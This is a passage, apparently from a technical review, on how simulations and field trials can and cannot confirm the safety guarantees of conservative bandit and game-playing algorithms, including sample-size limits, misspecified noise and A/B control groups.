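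The number of runs also limits how low a violation rate the experiments can confirm. Cheng calculates that 256 runs without a violation are consistent with a true rate of up to 1.16%, at 95% confidence. The theorem allowed a failure rate of 5%, or about 13 of the 256 runs, so the confidence regions were probably wider than they needed to be. CLUCB had no violations in 1,000 runs with δ = 0.001, which allows one failure on average. This result rules out a much higher rate but can't confirm that the rate is at most one in a thousand.

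A more serious limitation is that simulated rewards usually follow the model the learner assumes, with noise no larger than the assumed limit. The theorem already guarantees safety under those conditions, so the simulation mainly checks that the program works, as Cheng acknowledges. The guarantee depends heavily on these assumptions. If noise is normally distributed with twice the assumed standard deviation, a confidence interval designed to fail once in 10,000 times will fail about once in 20. Cheng says the study does not cover wrong noise limits, nonlinear rewards, parameters that drift over time or live retail traffic.

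Games avoid some of these problems because a simulation can follow the real rules exactly. Müller and colleagues tested their algorithm in simple games with several moves and report that the results confirmed their theory, even when the equilibrium left some actions unused. Their baseline is a mixture of actions, unlike the baselines in the table of designs. A simulation can also calculate each strategy's expected loss, which matters for a guarantee this small. In 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, counting a defeat as 1 and a draw as one half, luck alone typically moves an equilibrium player's total loss by about 41. Estimating the average total to within about 0.5 from results alone would take more than 6,000 matches of that length.

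A field trial would face the same difficulty, since a company sees clicks and sales but not mean rewards. If half the visitors click the old page and α = 0.1, a learner that showed only that page would still seem to have broken the constraint after 100 visitors about 14% of the time.

The company could show the old page to a random control group and compare the two click rates. With 800 visitors in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.025, so a shortfall of 0.05 would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. By the time 1,600 people had visited the site, the early rounds, when an unconstrained learner is most likely to break the constraint, would be over.
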